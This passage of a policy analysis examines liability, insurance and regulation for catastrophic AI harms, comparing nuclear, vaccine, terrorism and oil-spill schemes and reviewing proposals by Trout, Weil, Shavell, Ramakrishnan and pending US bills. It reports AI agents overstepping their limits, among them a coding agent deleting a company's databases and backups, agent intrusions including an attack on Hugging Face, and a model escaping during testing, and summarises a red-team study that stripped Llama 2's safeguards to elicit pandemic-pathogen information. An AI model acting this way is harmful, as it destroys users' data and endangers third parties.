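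Vaccines nevertheless became safer. During the 1990s the United States replaced the old whooping cough vaccine with one that caused fewer reactions, a change that years of lawsuits had failed to bring about. When a new rotavirus vaccine turned out to cause a rare bowel obstruction, reports to a federal monitoring system led to its withdrawal in 1999, about a year after its approval. Publicly funded research and regulators reduced risks that liability might otherwise have had to address.

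The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 gives manufacturers even more protection. When the health secretary declares an emergency, people harmed by a covered drug, vaccine or device can sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Everyone else must apply to a separate fund, usually within a year, and the fund pays nothing for pain and suffering. People filed about 14,000 claims over COVID-19 countermeasures, and by 2025 the fund had compensated only a few dozen. Congress wanted companies to produce countermeasures quickly, and it left the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) almost solely responsible for making sure they took care.

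### Terrorism and oil spills

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies without charging for it. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. Congress also limited the airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance coverage and set up a fund for the victims. Nearly all the families of the dead accepted its money and gave up their right to sue. Taxpayers provided all of the roughly $7 billion the fund paid, so it compensated people without making anyone more careful.

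The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. If an attack causes more than $200 million of insured losses, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the previous year, and the government pays 80% of the remainder. Their combined payments cannot exceed $100 billion a year. The government charges nothing in advance, but can recover some of its costs afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies, which is the same percentage for every business regardless of its security.

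The programme would be a poor fit for AI catastrophes. It covers only acts that people commit to coerce the public or the government, so it excludes a model acting on its own. It also pays only for losses that the underlying policy covers, and many policies exclude biological contamination.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, does more to preserve the incentive to be careful. The company responsible for an offshore well is strictly liable for the whole clean-up. Its liability for other damage is capped, but it loses the cap if it was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. The government raised the cap to about $168 million in 2023. It was $75 million when BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010. BP waived the cap, a judge later found the company grossly negligent, and the disaster cost it about $65 billion.

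| Scheme | Who is liable | Cap | Who pays above it | Accompanying regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | The operator, in practice | About $16bn per accident | Nobody is committed to; Congress must consider it | Federal licences and resident inspectors |
| Childhood vaccines | A federal fund, in most cases | $250,000 for pain and suffering; $250,000 for a death | Nobody | FDA approval and injury reporting |
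| Emergency countermeasures | Nobody, except for wilful misconduct | Fixed benefits from a federal fund | Nobody | FDA approval or emergency authorisation |
| Terrorism | Whoever ordinary law makes liable | $100bn a year for insurers and government together | Nobody | Insurers must offer cover; separate security rules for some industries |
| Offshore oil spills | The well's operator or leaseholder | About $168m, excluding clean-up; none after gross negligence or a safety violation | A fund financed mainly by a tax on oil, within limits | Federal permits and inspections |

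A federal agency must approve nuclear power, vaccines and offshore drilling in advance, and it continues to monitor them. A liability cap for AI developers modelled on those industries' liability schemes would protect developers without the licensing that made the schemes tolerable, unless Congress also created a licensing system for AI.

### Trout's proposal for frontier AI

Trout's 2024 plan, modeled on nuclear power, would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the involvement of biological weapons or critical infrastructure. Ordinary tort law would still govern everything else.

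For these events, the developer's liability would be strict, capped and exclusive, meaning that victims could not sue the company that deployed the model. The developer would also have to carry insurance. Trout argues that the developer can usually prevent a catastrophe at the lowest cost, and that concentrating liability on a few companies reduces litigation and makes better use of scarce insurance capacity. However, deployers would lose a reason to be careful. In the earlier example, the logistics company that gave its agent too much access would not be liable to the hospital.

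*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure losses that no private insurer could pay, and charge developers a fee for each large training run. In the example used for Weil's formula, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $50 million, the same amount the developer expected to pay in punitive damages. But under Trout's scheme the developer pays in advance, even if no near miss ever happens, so the scheme could cover a biological attack that comes without warning. The fee would also prevent start-ups that could not afford it from training these models.

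To estimate the probability, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. Respondents earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, honest answers earn the most, provided that respondents expect most of the others to be honest, and the payments don't depend on whether a catastrophe later occurs. Because developers would want to understate the risk, the government could ignore each company's own answers when setting that company's fee.

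This may produce honest answers, but it cannot produce knowledge that the experts do not have. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Trout's fee might also repeat a fault he finds in the nuclear scheme. The federal government used to charge reactor operators based on their plants' maximum power output, which rewarded them for building smaller plants but not for running them more safely. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms. A fee based only on effective compute would reward smaller models but not better safeguards. He does mention individual fees, which the scheme would need in order to reward care.

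The government would use some of the money to match developers' contributions to safety research. Under the formula he favours, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing, but if four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. Companies therefore gain most by supporting research that their competitors also find useful. Weil's prizes and subsidies were meant to encourage this too.

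### Whether a cap is a subsidy

Critics of the nuclear scheme call its cap a subsidy, because the public bears the losses above it and the industry does not pay for that protection. A subsidised company will take too little care and run too many risky projects. Trout replies that insolvency already caps liability. A law that sets the cap well above what a developer could pay, and requires the developer to insure up to the cap, exposes it to more liability than it faces now. Tepco's case supports him, since its liability was unlimited in law but not fully so in practice.

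Trout's reply depends on figures that have changed. He suggested that a cap much above $200 billion would probably make developers less active without making them more careful. In 2024, $200 billion was more than OpenAI's valuation, but by November 2026 it was less than a sixth of the company's $1.25 trillion valuation.

The $500 million safeguard discussed earlier halves a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $2 trillion loss. The table shows how much it would save two developers, assuming that insurers and the government charge for expected losses and can see how much the safeguard reduces the risk.

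| Rule | Developer worth $100bn | Developer worth $1.25tn |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability, no insurance | $50m | $625m |
| Liability capped at $200bn and fully insured | $100m | $100m |
| The same cap, plus a state fee for losses above it | $1bn | $1bn |

Combining the cap with insurance doubles the smaller developer's incentive, as Trout predicts, but leads the larger one to drop a safeguard it would otherwise have bought. Adding the state fee solves the problem for both. A legislature that adopted the cap without the fee, perhaps because the industry lobbied against the fee, would subsidize the largest developers. Private insurers would also have to provide $200 billion of cover, ten times what Trout considers the commercial limit.

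### When insurers reduce risk

In a 2025 paper, Trout revises part of his earlier argument. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research. He was surprised to conclude that, for the largest developers, inability to pay is not the main problem insurance could correct. Companies such as Google and Microsoft could easily pay a $20 billion claim. But this conclusion covers only insurable losses, and those companies could still be unable to pay for a pandemic.

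He sees more potential for insurance to correct other failings. Developers race for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and each underinvests in safety research that would also help its rivals. An insurer that covered them all could fund the research and share the results. A cautious insurer could also use its premium to signal to an optimistic founder that the risk is higher than the founder thinks.

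Insurers do not always take on this role. They can reduce what they pay by helping customers avoid liability instead of harm, for instance by keeping damaging findings out of written reports. Competing insurers may charge too little to win business. Insurers also struggle with harms that surface decades later and with losses caused by criminals, so they are less suited to covering the pathogen case than a model that escapes during testing. Trout finds that insurers put the most effort into a few large policies, where one claim could cause them serious losses.

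Trout would require a handful of frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophes, and would prohibit them from using insurers they own. He expects little from a broader law that requires many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would buy policies from their own insurers.

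Insurers told him that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the insured amount each year, but would probably offer little above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make the insurance industry form a pool if the developers refused. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who understand the models better than outside insurers do. But the companies it was supposed to discipline would also own it, and they might all prefer low premiums to strict inspections.

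### Insurance for publishing model weights

An earlier proposal focused on open-weight models. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which 17 people posed as bioterrorists and questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The original version usually refused to help. The other, which had been retrained for about $200 to remove its safeguards, nearly always tried to help and gave some participants most of the key information about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. No participant got all of that information. The exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it showed how easily safeguards can be removed but not how much the model added to what participants could have found online.

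Gopal and colleagues proposed that anyone who publishes a model's weights, or lets someone steal them, should be liable for a resulting catastrophe if the risk was foreseeable, no matter who carried out the attack. Developers would have to insure against this liability or face severe criminal penalties. The premium would rise with the model's biological abilities, and a model with no feasible route to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure.

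The proposal would have closed the gap that lets developers blame whoever altered their model. But an insurer normally controls its risk by demanding improvements or declining to renew the policy, and neither works once the model's weights are published. The weights would still be in circulation after the policy expired, and a claim might arrive decades later.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers have been moving to exclude AI risk from general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injuring other people or damaging their property. In late 2025, the press reported that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to aicentral. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion immediately.

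In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard policies for much of the American market introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains. Another applies to finished products. A company that builds a chatbot into its product could therefore lose cover for injuries the chatbot causes to customers when it renews its policy.

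Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now state explicitly that they cover security failures caused by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). But a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 of it for AI claims, and some insurers exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers. Most cyber policies are also written for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's databases and backups in nine seconds, using access that the company had given it, so there was arguably no breach for a cyber policy to cover.

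Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, published in August 2026, found that insurers had mostly responded to that summer's agent intrusions by clarifying the wording of existing cyber policies, rather than rushing to exclude AI. QBE said AI amplifies cyber risk but is not a new kind of risk. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specific cover for problems such as underperforming models and false outputs. But an executive at Verisk said some insurers were discussing exclusions for failures that spread from one model to many organisations. Cyber insurers together collected nearly $15 billion in premiums in 2025, less than the single $20 billion loss in the first example.

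The victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face is more likely to have useful insurance than the AI agent's developer. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. The developer's cyber policy may not cover an attack on someone else. The developer's professional liability policy usually requires a wrongful act by the company, and the insurer might argue that the agent's attack was deliberate and therefore excluded.

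Even a policy that applies may pay little, depending on how many events the insurer counts. Suppose agents break into 100 of a company's systems and cause $80,000 of damage to each, and the policy has a $100,000 deductible for each event. The company can claim $7.9 million, up to the policy's limit, if the intrusions count as one event, but nothing if they count as 100, because each loss is then below the deductible.

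## Liability compared with rules before release, and the bills that combine them

A requirement to carry insurance is a kind of regulation, because a developer that can't find an insurer can't release its model. A government can also regulate more directly, by requiring particular tests and safeguards or by forbidding a release until someone outside the company has reviewed the model. These rules apply whether or not anyone is injured, and they don't depend on a victim winning a lawsuit or on the developer being able to pay damages. However, officials have to know what to require.

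### Shavell's four considerations

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between the two tools:

- Knowledge: if the company knows more than officials about the danger and the cost of reducing it, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company.
- Ability to pay: a rule can bind a judgment-proof company, which liability would not sufficiently deter.
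- Escaping suit: liability also loses force if victims can't tell who harmed them, can't prove it or don't bother to sue.
- Administrative cost: courts spend money only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to check companies that would never have harmed anyone.

Shavell thinks these considerations roughly explain existing law, which leaves everyday accidents mostly to the courts but directly regulates many activities that threaten health or the environment. AI models can cause both kinds of harm, so the same mix of liability and regulation is unlikely to suit every use of AI.

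In biological misuse, the developer knows its model and safeguards best, but public health and intelligence agencies know more about which pathogens are most dangerous and who is trying to get them, and they can't share all of it with every company. Rules also have an advantage over liability because no developer could pay for an epidemic, and an injured bystander would struggle to prove causation, so the developer might escape suit. Reviewing every release would cost little relative to the risk, because few companies build frontier models. If ten developers each released five models a year and each review cost $10 million, the total would be $500 million a year. In the earlier example of a $2 trillion loss, one safeguard on one release prevented $1 billion in expected harm, twice the annual cost of all the reviews.

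For large cyberattacks, some considerations favor liability and others favor rules. Attack methods change quickly, and developers and security firms follow them more closely than most officials can, so a detailed rule might be out of date within months. A large developer could pay for an outage as costly as CrowdStrike's, but a start-up could not. Developers are also likely to escape suit, because the economic loss rule bars many claims and companies that suffer intrusions may prefer not to sue. It would be sensible to combine a few general duties, such as isolating models during tests, monitoring agents and reporting intrusions, with liability for whatever those duties miss.

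Liability is best suited to chatbot injuries like the death of Adam Raine. The developer has records of the conversations and can test changes to the product. The user's family often has the records too, so it knows which model was involved. A large developer can pay a verdict of a few million dollars. Reviewing thousands of chatbot apps in advance would be expensive, and most will never injure anyone. But some precautions, such as directing suicidal users to a crisis line, are inexpensive and clearly worthwhile for nearly every such app, so it makes sense to require them by rule without waiting for a verdict.

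| | Biological misuse | Large cyberattack | Chatbot injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more | Developers about models, governments about pathogens and attackers | Mostly developers and security firms | The developer |
| Can the developer pay? | Not for an epidemic | Often, if it is large | Usually, if it is large |
| Chance of escaping suit | High | High for purely financial losses | Lower |
| Cost of checking every release | Low for the size of the risk | Moderate | High |
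| Better main tool | Rules before release | Both | Liability |

### Why both can work better than either

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that the regulator doesn't know enough about the risk and that companies may avoid being sued or be unable to pay in full. He finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on one.

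Suppose a regulator can't tell a fairly safe release from a riskier one. Each developer could add a filter for $4 million and then monitoring for another $6 million.

| | Safer release | Riskier release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented by the $4m filter | $10m | $20m |
| Further harm prevented by the $6m monitoring | $2m | $20m |

The filter is worth buying for both releases, and the monitoring only for the riskier one. If liability is strict but victims recover only a third of their losses, the safer developer would save $3.3 million in damages by adding the filter. That is less than the filter costs, so the developer wouldn't buy it. The riskier developer would save $6.7 million from each precaution and would buy both. The next table compares four policies by the harm they prevent minus the cost of the precautions.

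| Policy | Safer release has | Riskier release has | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Neither | Both | $30m |
| Rule requiring the filter, no liability | Filter | Filter | $22m |
| Rule requiring both, no liability | Both | Both | $32m |
| Rule requiring the filter, plus liability | Filter | Both | $36m |

Without liability, a regulator should require both precautions, even though monitoring is a waste of money for the safer release. If developers can also be sued, the regulator can require only the filter and rely on the threat of lawsuits to make the riskier developer add monitoring. This works only if victims can recover enough of their losses. If they recovered 5%, as the opioid settlements may have provided, liability would not lead either developer to buy any precautions, and it would be better to require both.

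With the same figures, if installing the required filter shielded developers from all lawsuits, the riskier developer would drop the monitoring, and the net benefit would fall from $36 million to $22 million.

### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a useful supplement afterwards. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main policy tool, with other policies covering what it misses. Weil and van der Merwe and colleagues disagree somewhat about each of the four premises behind deterrence.

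Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts may take years or decades to establish the rules on developers' liability, partly because most good claims settle before a court rules on them. They also doubt that judges and juries can easily assess whether a developer took reasonable care. Weil agrees that waiting for judges could take too long. He wants legislatures to impose strict liability in advance, so that courts would not have to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. His proposal therefore defends existing tort law less than the word "centrepiece" might suggest.

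Van der Merwe and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of proof with a criminal who uses a model to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. They add that damage to elections or public information is hard to fit into any one person's claim. Weil accepts the point about elections, but thinks most AI harm will be easier to trace than harm from climate change. A government can tax carbon because a tonne of carbon dioxide adds a roughly known amount of risk, though nobody can trace a particular flood to it. He expects the reverse with AI, where the risk added by one decision in a laboratory is obscure but the victim can often identify the model. That is plausible when an agent hacks a hospital or a chatbot contributes to a death, but much less so for fraud, where victims may have only statistical evidence.

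Liability's widest gap is disasters whose damages a developer can't pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that regulation is the obvious remedy. Weil would address the gap with punitive damages for near misses, but these are least useful for biological misuse, where Shavell's considerations also most favour rules.

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a problem with relying on liability to make developers careful. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. Suppose a release would earn $10 million but has a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion loss. The expected harm is $20 million, so nobody should release the model. But if several developers estimate the chance separately, one that puts it at 0.2% will expect to pay only $4 million in damages and will release the model. A rule can require the same precaution from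 every developer, whatever each believes about its own model.

Weil's answer is to require more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. But the same problem could arise among insurers, because the one that most underestimates the risk may offer the lowest premium and win the business.

Weil also argues that developers facing full liability would already adopt any clearly worthwhile measure. This is a good argument against detailed rules for ordinary products, but it assumes that developers expect to pay for most of the harm they cause, and they have little reason to expect that for an epidemic. His stronger argument is that rules tend to enforce known safety practices and do little to encourage the discovery of new ones.

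The two sides also disagree about nuclear power. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention the Price-Anderson Act as an example of legislation changing liability. Weil rejects it as a model because engineers know how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of an arbitrarily capable AI system. He thinks no rules short of a worldwide ban above some level of capability could guarantee it, so developers should bear the remaining risk. But the same ignorance also weakens liability. If no adequate safeguard exists, a developer can avoid the risk only by holding the model back, and a company that can't pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to do that.

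Weil accepts several roles for government outside tort law. He would consider regulating open-weight releases directly, because liability can't address the pressure they put on rivals. He would also allow some security rules, along with government help, because a private company may be unable to stop a foreign state from stealing its model. He would rather reward AI's wider benefits with subsidies than with weaker liability. In practice, the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, and they differ mainly on which tool a legislature should adopt first.

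### Ramakrishnan's change of mind

In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that rules before release might be premature, because dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged, and that the United States should build on tort law instead. He revised that view in his 2026 article, writing that such capabilities are now emerging and that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to let officials or independent experts check that they do.

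He also points to a problem economists call gambling for resurrection. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has already caused a disaster and expects to owe $150 billion when the case ends. If it behaves cautiously, its owners will be left with nothing. Rushing out a new model might have an even chance of earning $60 billion or losing $80 billion. On average that loses $10 billion, but if the gamble succeeds, the company is worth $160 billion and the owners keep $10 billion after paying the damages. If it fails, the owners lose nothing more, and the victims collect less. The threat of a huge judgment could therefore make a developer less careful while it waits for trial.

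Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislatures could reduce these problems. A developer that injured someone could owe extra damages if it had not looked for and disclosed the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, a developer's directors and officers could be personally liable if it had used no outside evaluators, or had omitted a safety measure that a comparable developer was using. The last condition would give a developer reason to copy its most careful rival. He doubts that such changes would be enough, especially for harms that would bankrupt the company.

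### Ball's private certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that set heightened safety standards and check whether developers meet them. Developers would join voluntarily, and those that met the standards would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

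Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough, and wants several private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. They would examine the whole company instead of one model at a time, because developers update their models constantly and a legal threshold based on today's most powerful model soon covers ordinary ones. The standards could cover training data, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, monitoring of dangerous requests and government testing before release. A private body could also pass safety information between competitors, who might face antitrust problems if they shared it directly.

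Developers may choose the most lenient body. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Ball expects government oversight to prevent a race to the bottom. But the overseers would need enough expertise to recognise a lax standard, and he doubts that a regulator would have it.

The protection would bar the bystander's claim in the pathogen case, because the attacker misused the model, but apparently not the patient's claim in the hospital case, where the model acted on its own. Removing liability would weaken deterrence relatively little for an epidemic whose damages the developer could never have paid, and more for fraud or a small attack, where the developer could pay. In both kinds of misuse, victims would lose their best source of compensation unless the legislature also created a fund.

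An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, adopted much of this plan. Certification by an approved private body would have given the developer a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage.

### How safety rules affect lawsuits

If a defendant broke a safety rule, that can help the claimant prove negligence. In California, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. The defendant can rebut the presumption. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promised a biological test in its framework and then skipped it, the bystander could cite the violation of SB 53 as well as the failure to test. He would still have to prove that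 the test would have prevented the attack.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards already have legal force through negligence law, because American courts consider what was reasonable, not merely what was common. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats without working radios towed barges into a storm. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. An AI developer could likewise be negligent for omitting an affordable safeguard that its competitors also omit.

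Complying with regulations does not usually defeat a liability claim, but a legislature can make it a defense. Michigan barred most suits over FDA-approved drugs in 1995 and repealed that protection in 2023. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a broad, unconditional shield from liability for AI companies would be a mistake. They are also cautious about shields that depend on compliance, because a company that meets the standard has little reason to exceed it, and safety practice could stop improving while the field is still young.

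Federal rules can also override state tort claims, an effect called pre-emption. Sometimes Congress provides for this expressly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during heart treatment, and the Supreme Court held that federal law barred the patient's claims because the FDA had approved the device after a detailed review, a process that took 1,200 hours on average. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her arm after a drug injection. The Court let her keep her award, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label, because the company could have strengthened its warning without breaking federal law.

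Pre-emption is easiest to defend when officials have examined the product as closely as they did in *Riegel*, but it can also apply when Congress seems to have preserved lawsuits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal safety rules deliberately let carmakers choose among several ways of protecting drivers in a crash. The Court barred a claim that Honda should have installed an airbag, even though the statute said that compliance did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. If a federal AI rule gave developers a similar choice of safeguards, they could argue that no state jury may penalise them for choosing a weaker one. If Congress wanted to keep lawsuits available, it would need to say so very clearly.

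### The administration's preference for liability

In autumn 2026, senior members of the Trump administration argued that existing liability law was a better answer to dangerous AI than new rules. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not give the laboratories a "liability shield". He said OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and that the laboratories could slow down whenever they wanted. Eastland reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, also preferred existing liability law to new rules. Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand.

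Support for liability extended beyond the administration. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* lists as supporters Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan said existing law contains no exemption for AI. Supporters may agree less than they appear to, since people can favour liability as a substitute for regulation or as an addition to it.

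On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force, responded to a breach disclosed by Anthropic. It told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, according to Eastland, but did not specify what would happen if they didn't. A duty to disclose is a rule, not a form of liability. It could make lawsuits more effective by helping victims learn whose model had harmed them, though companies are more likely to obey it if a statute sets a deadline and a penalty.

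Legal experts doubt that existing law can do so much. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether developers are responsible for securing their models against harm or whether users share that responsibility. Experts quoted by The Indian Express expect some clear cases, such as one against a company whose executives understood a predicted danger, but say other claims depend on proving human knowledge or intent. One of them, Woodrow Hartzog of Boston University, can imagine a judgment large enough to destroy a company but has not seen one yet.

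The administration also wants to limit state AI laws, even though most of the liability it relies on comes from state law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Depending on how Congress wrote that restriction, it could block claims like the bystander's.

Bessent is right that a shield would be good business for the developers, but refusing one only leaves the law as it is.

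### What the bills would change

The most general federal proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would allow product liability claims over AI systems for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. Deployers who misuse a system and harm someone could also be liable. Individuals, classes, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue in federal court, as Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) explains. The bill would largely settle whether a model is a product, but it would do much less about the difficulty of proving causation or a developer's inability to pay.

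In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act. Developers would face claims based on negligence, strict liability and warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Three of its provisions would remove obstacles described earlier:

- It covers financial harm, so the shop whose card reader stopped working in a cyberattack might have a claim despite the economic loss rule.
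- Claimants would not have to propose a safer design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable", which could help where a developer says that open weights are a different product with no safer equivalent.
- A developer and deployer that both contributed to the harm would be jointly and severally liable in every state.

The draft would also make contracts that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, and would repeal section 230 after two years. It would override some state AI rules but let states provide more protection. Barnes & Thornburg expects many state laws to survive, though after *Geier*, courts could still disagree about which ones do.

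Other proposals focus on agents. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have put forward an AI Agent Accountability Act. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would clarify when developers are liable for their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Making third-party suits easier could help the hospital and its patients, who never agreed to deal with the developer.

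Illinois considered a bill that goes in the opposite direction, SB 3444, which would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" under certain conditions. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The state has not enacted it, but did enact SB 315, a separate bill on frontier AI.

| Proposal | Whom it covers | Liability or protection | Harms covered | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
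| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers who misuse a system | Product liability in federal court | Physical, psychological, financial and reputational harm; property damage | Introduced September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers, and deployers who substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Negligence, strict liability and warranty | Much the same | Draft released March 2026 |
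| CLAIM Act | Developers of agents | Clearer liability and easier suits by third parties | Harm caused by agents | Draft released October 2026 |
| California SB 813, early version | Developers with private certification | Certification as a defence | Personal injury and property damage | Introduced 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of frontier models | Immunity unless they act intentionally or recklessly | Critical harms | Not enacted |

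The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office on 3 January 2027. Any federal bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### SB 3444 applied to one release

Suppose a developer spends more than $100 million on computing power to train a model, which makes it a frontier model under SB 3444. The developer carelessly releases the model with a weak filter, and a criminal uses it to make a biological weapon and kills 100 people in Chicago.

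The deaths count as a critical harm. The bill defines that term to include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, when someone uses the model to create a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covers harm on that scale from a model that acts on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

To qualify for protection, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a transparency report about the model and a safety and security protocol on its website. The protocol explains how the company tests for severe risks and tries to reduce them. Instead of publishing these documents, the developer could agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements or make a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

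To recover damages from the developer, the families would have to prove something worse than carelessness with the filter, for example that managers knew of an obvious danger and ignored it. The criminal would almost certainly be unable to pay, so the families would bear the loss, with some help from life insurance, charities and public benefits.

At $1.25 million per death, the figure assumed earlier, the families would lose claims worth $125 million. OpenAI's November valuation was 10,000 times that amount. The shield would therefore cover many disasters that the largest developers could easily pay for, as well as those that would bankrupt them.

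It would also change which safeguards a developer buys. Suppose the attack had a 1% chance of happening, and a $500,000 improvement to the filter would have halved it. Under full liability, the improvement would be worth buying because it would reduce the developer's expected damages by 0.5% of $125 million, or $625,000. The developer would save nothing in damages with the shield. At $14.2 million per death prevented, the improvement is worth $7.1 million to society.

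The threshold of 100 victims can also give a company thinking only about damages a reason not to improve its monitoring. Suppose an attack would kill 150 people, but better monitoring lets the developer cut off the criminal early, and only 50 die or suffer serious injury. If the developer had been careless about the filter, it could owe $62.5 million for the 50 deaths, but nothing if all 150 had died.

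Supporters of SB 3444 can argue that fear of ruinous lawsuits might keep useful models off the market, and that published protocols let outsiders criticise a developer's safety work. Federal liability protection for emergency vaccines rests on a similar concern about lawsuits, but it comes with regulatory review and a compensation fund. SB 3444 includes neither, and a developer could qualify for its protection just by publishing documents.

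The protection might also not extend beyond Illinois. If the attack had killed people in Indiana as well, their families could ask a court to apply Indiana law, under which the Illinois protection might not apply. The developer could then owe damages for some victims of the same attack and nothing for others, depending on where they died.
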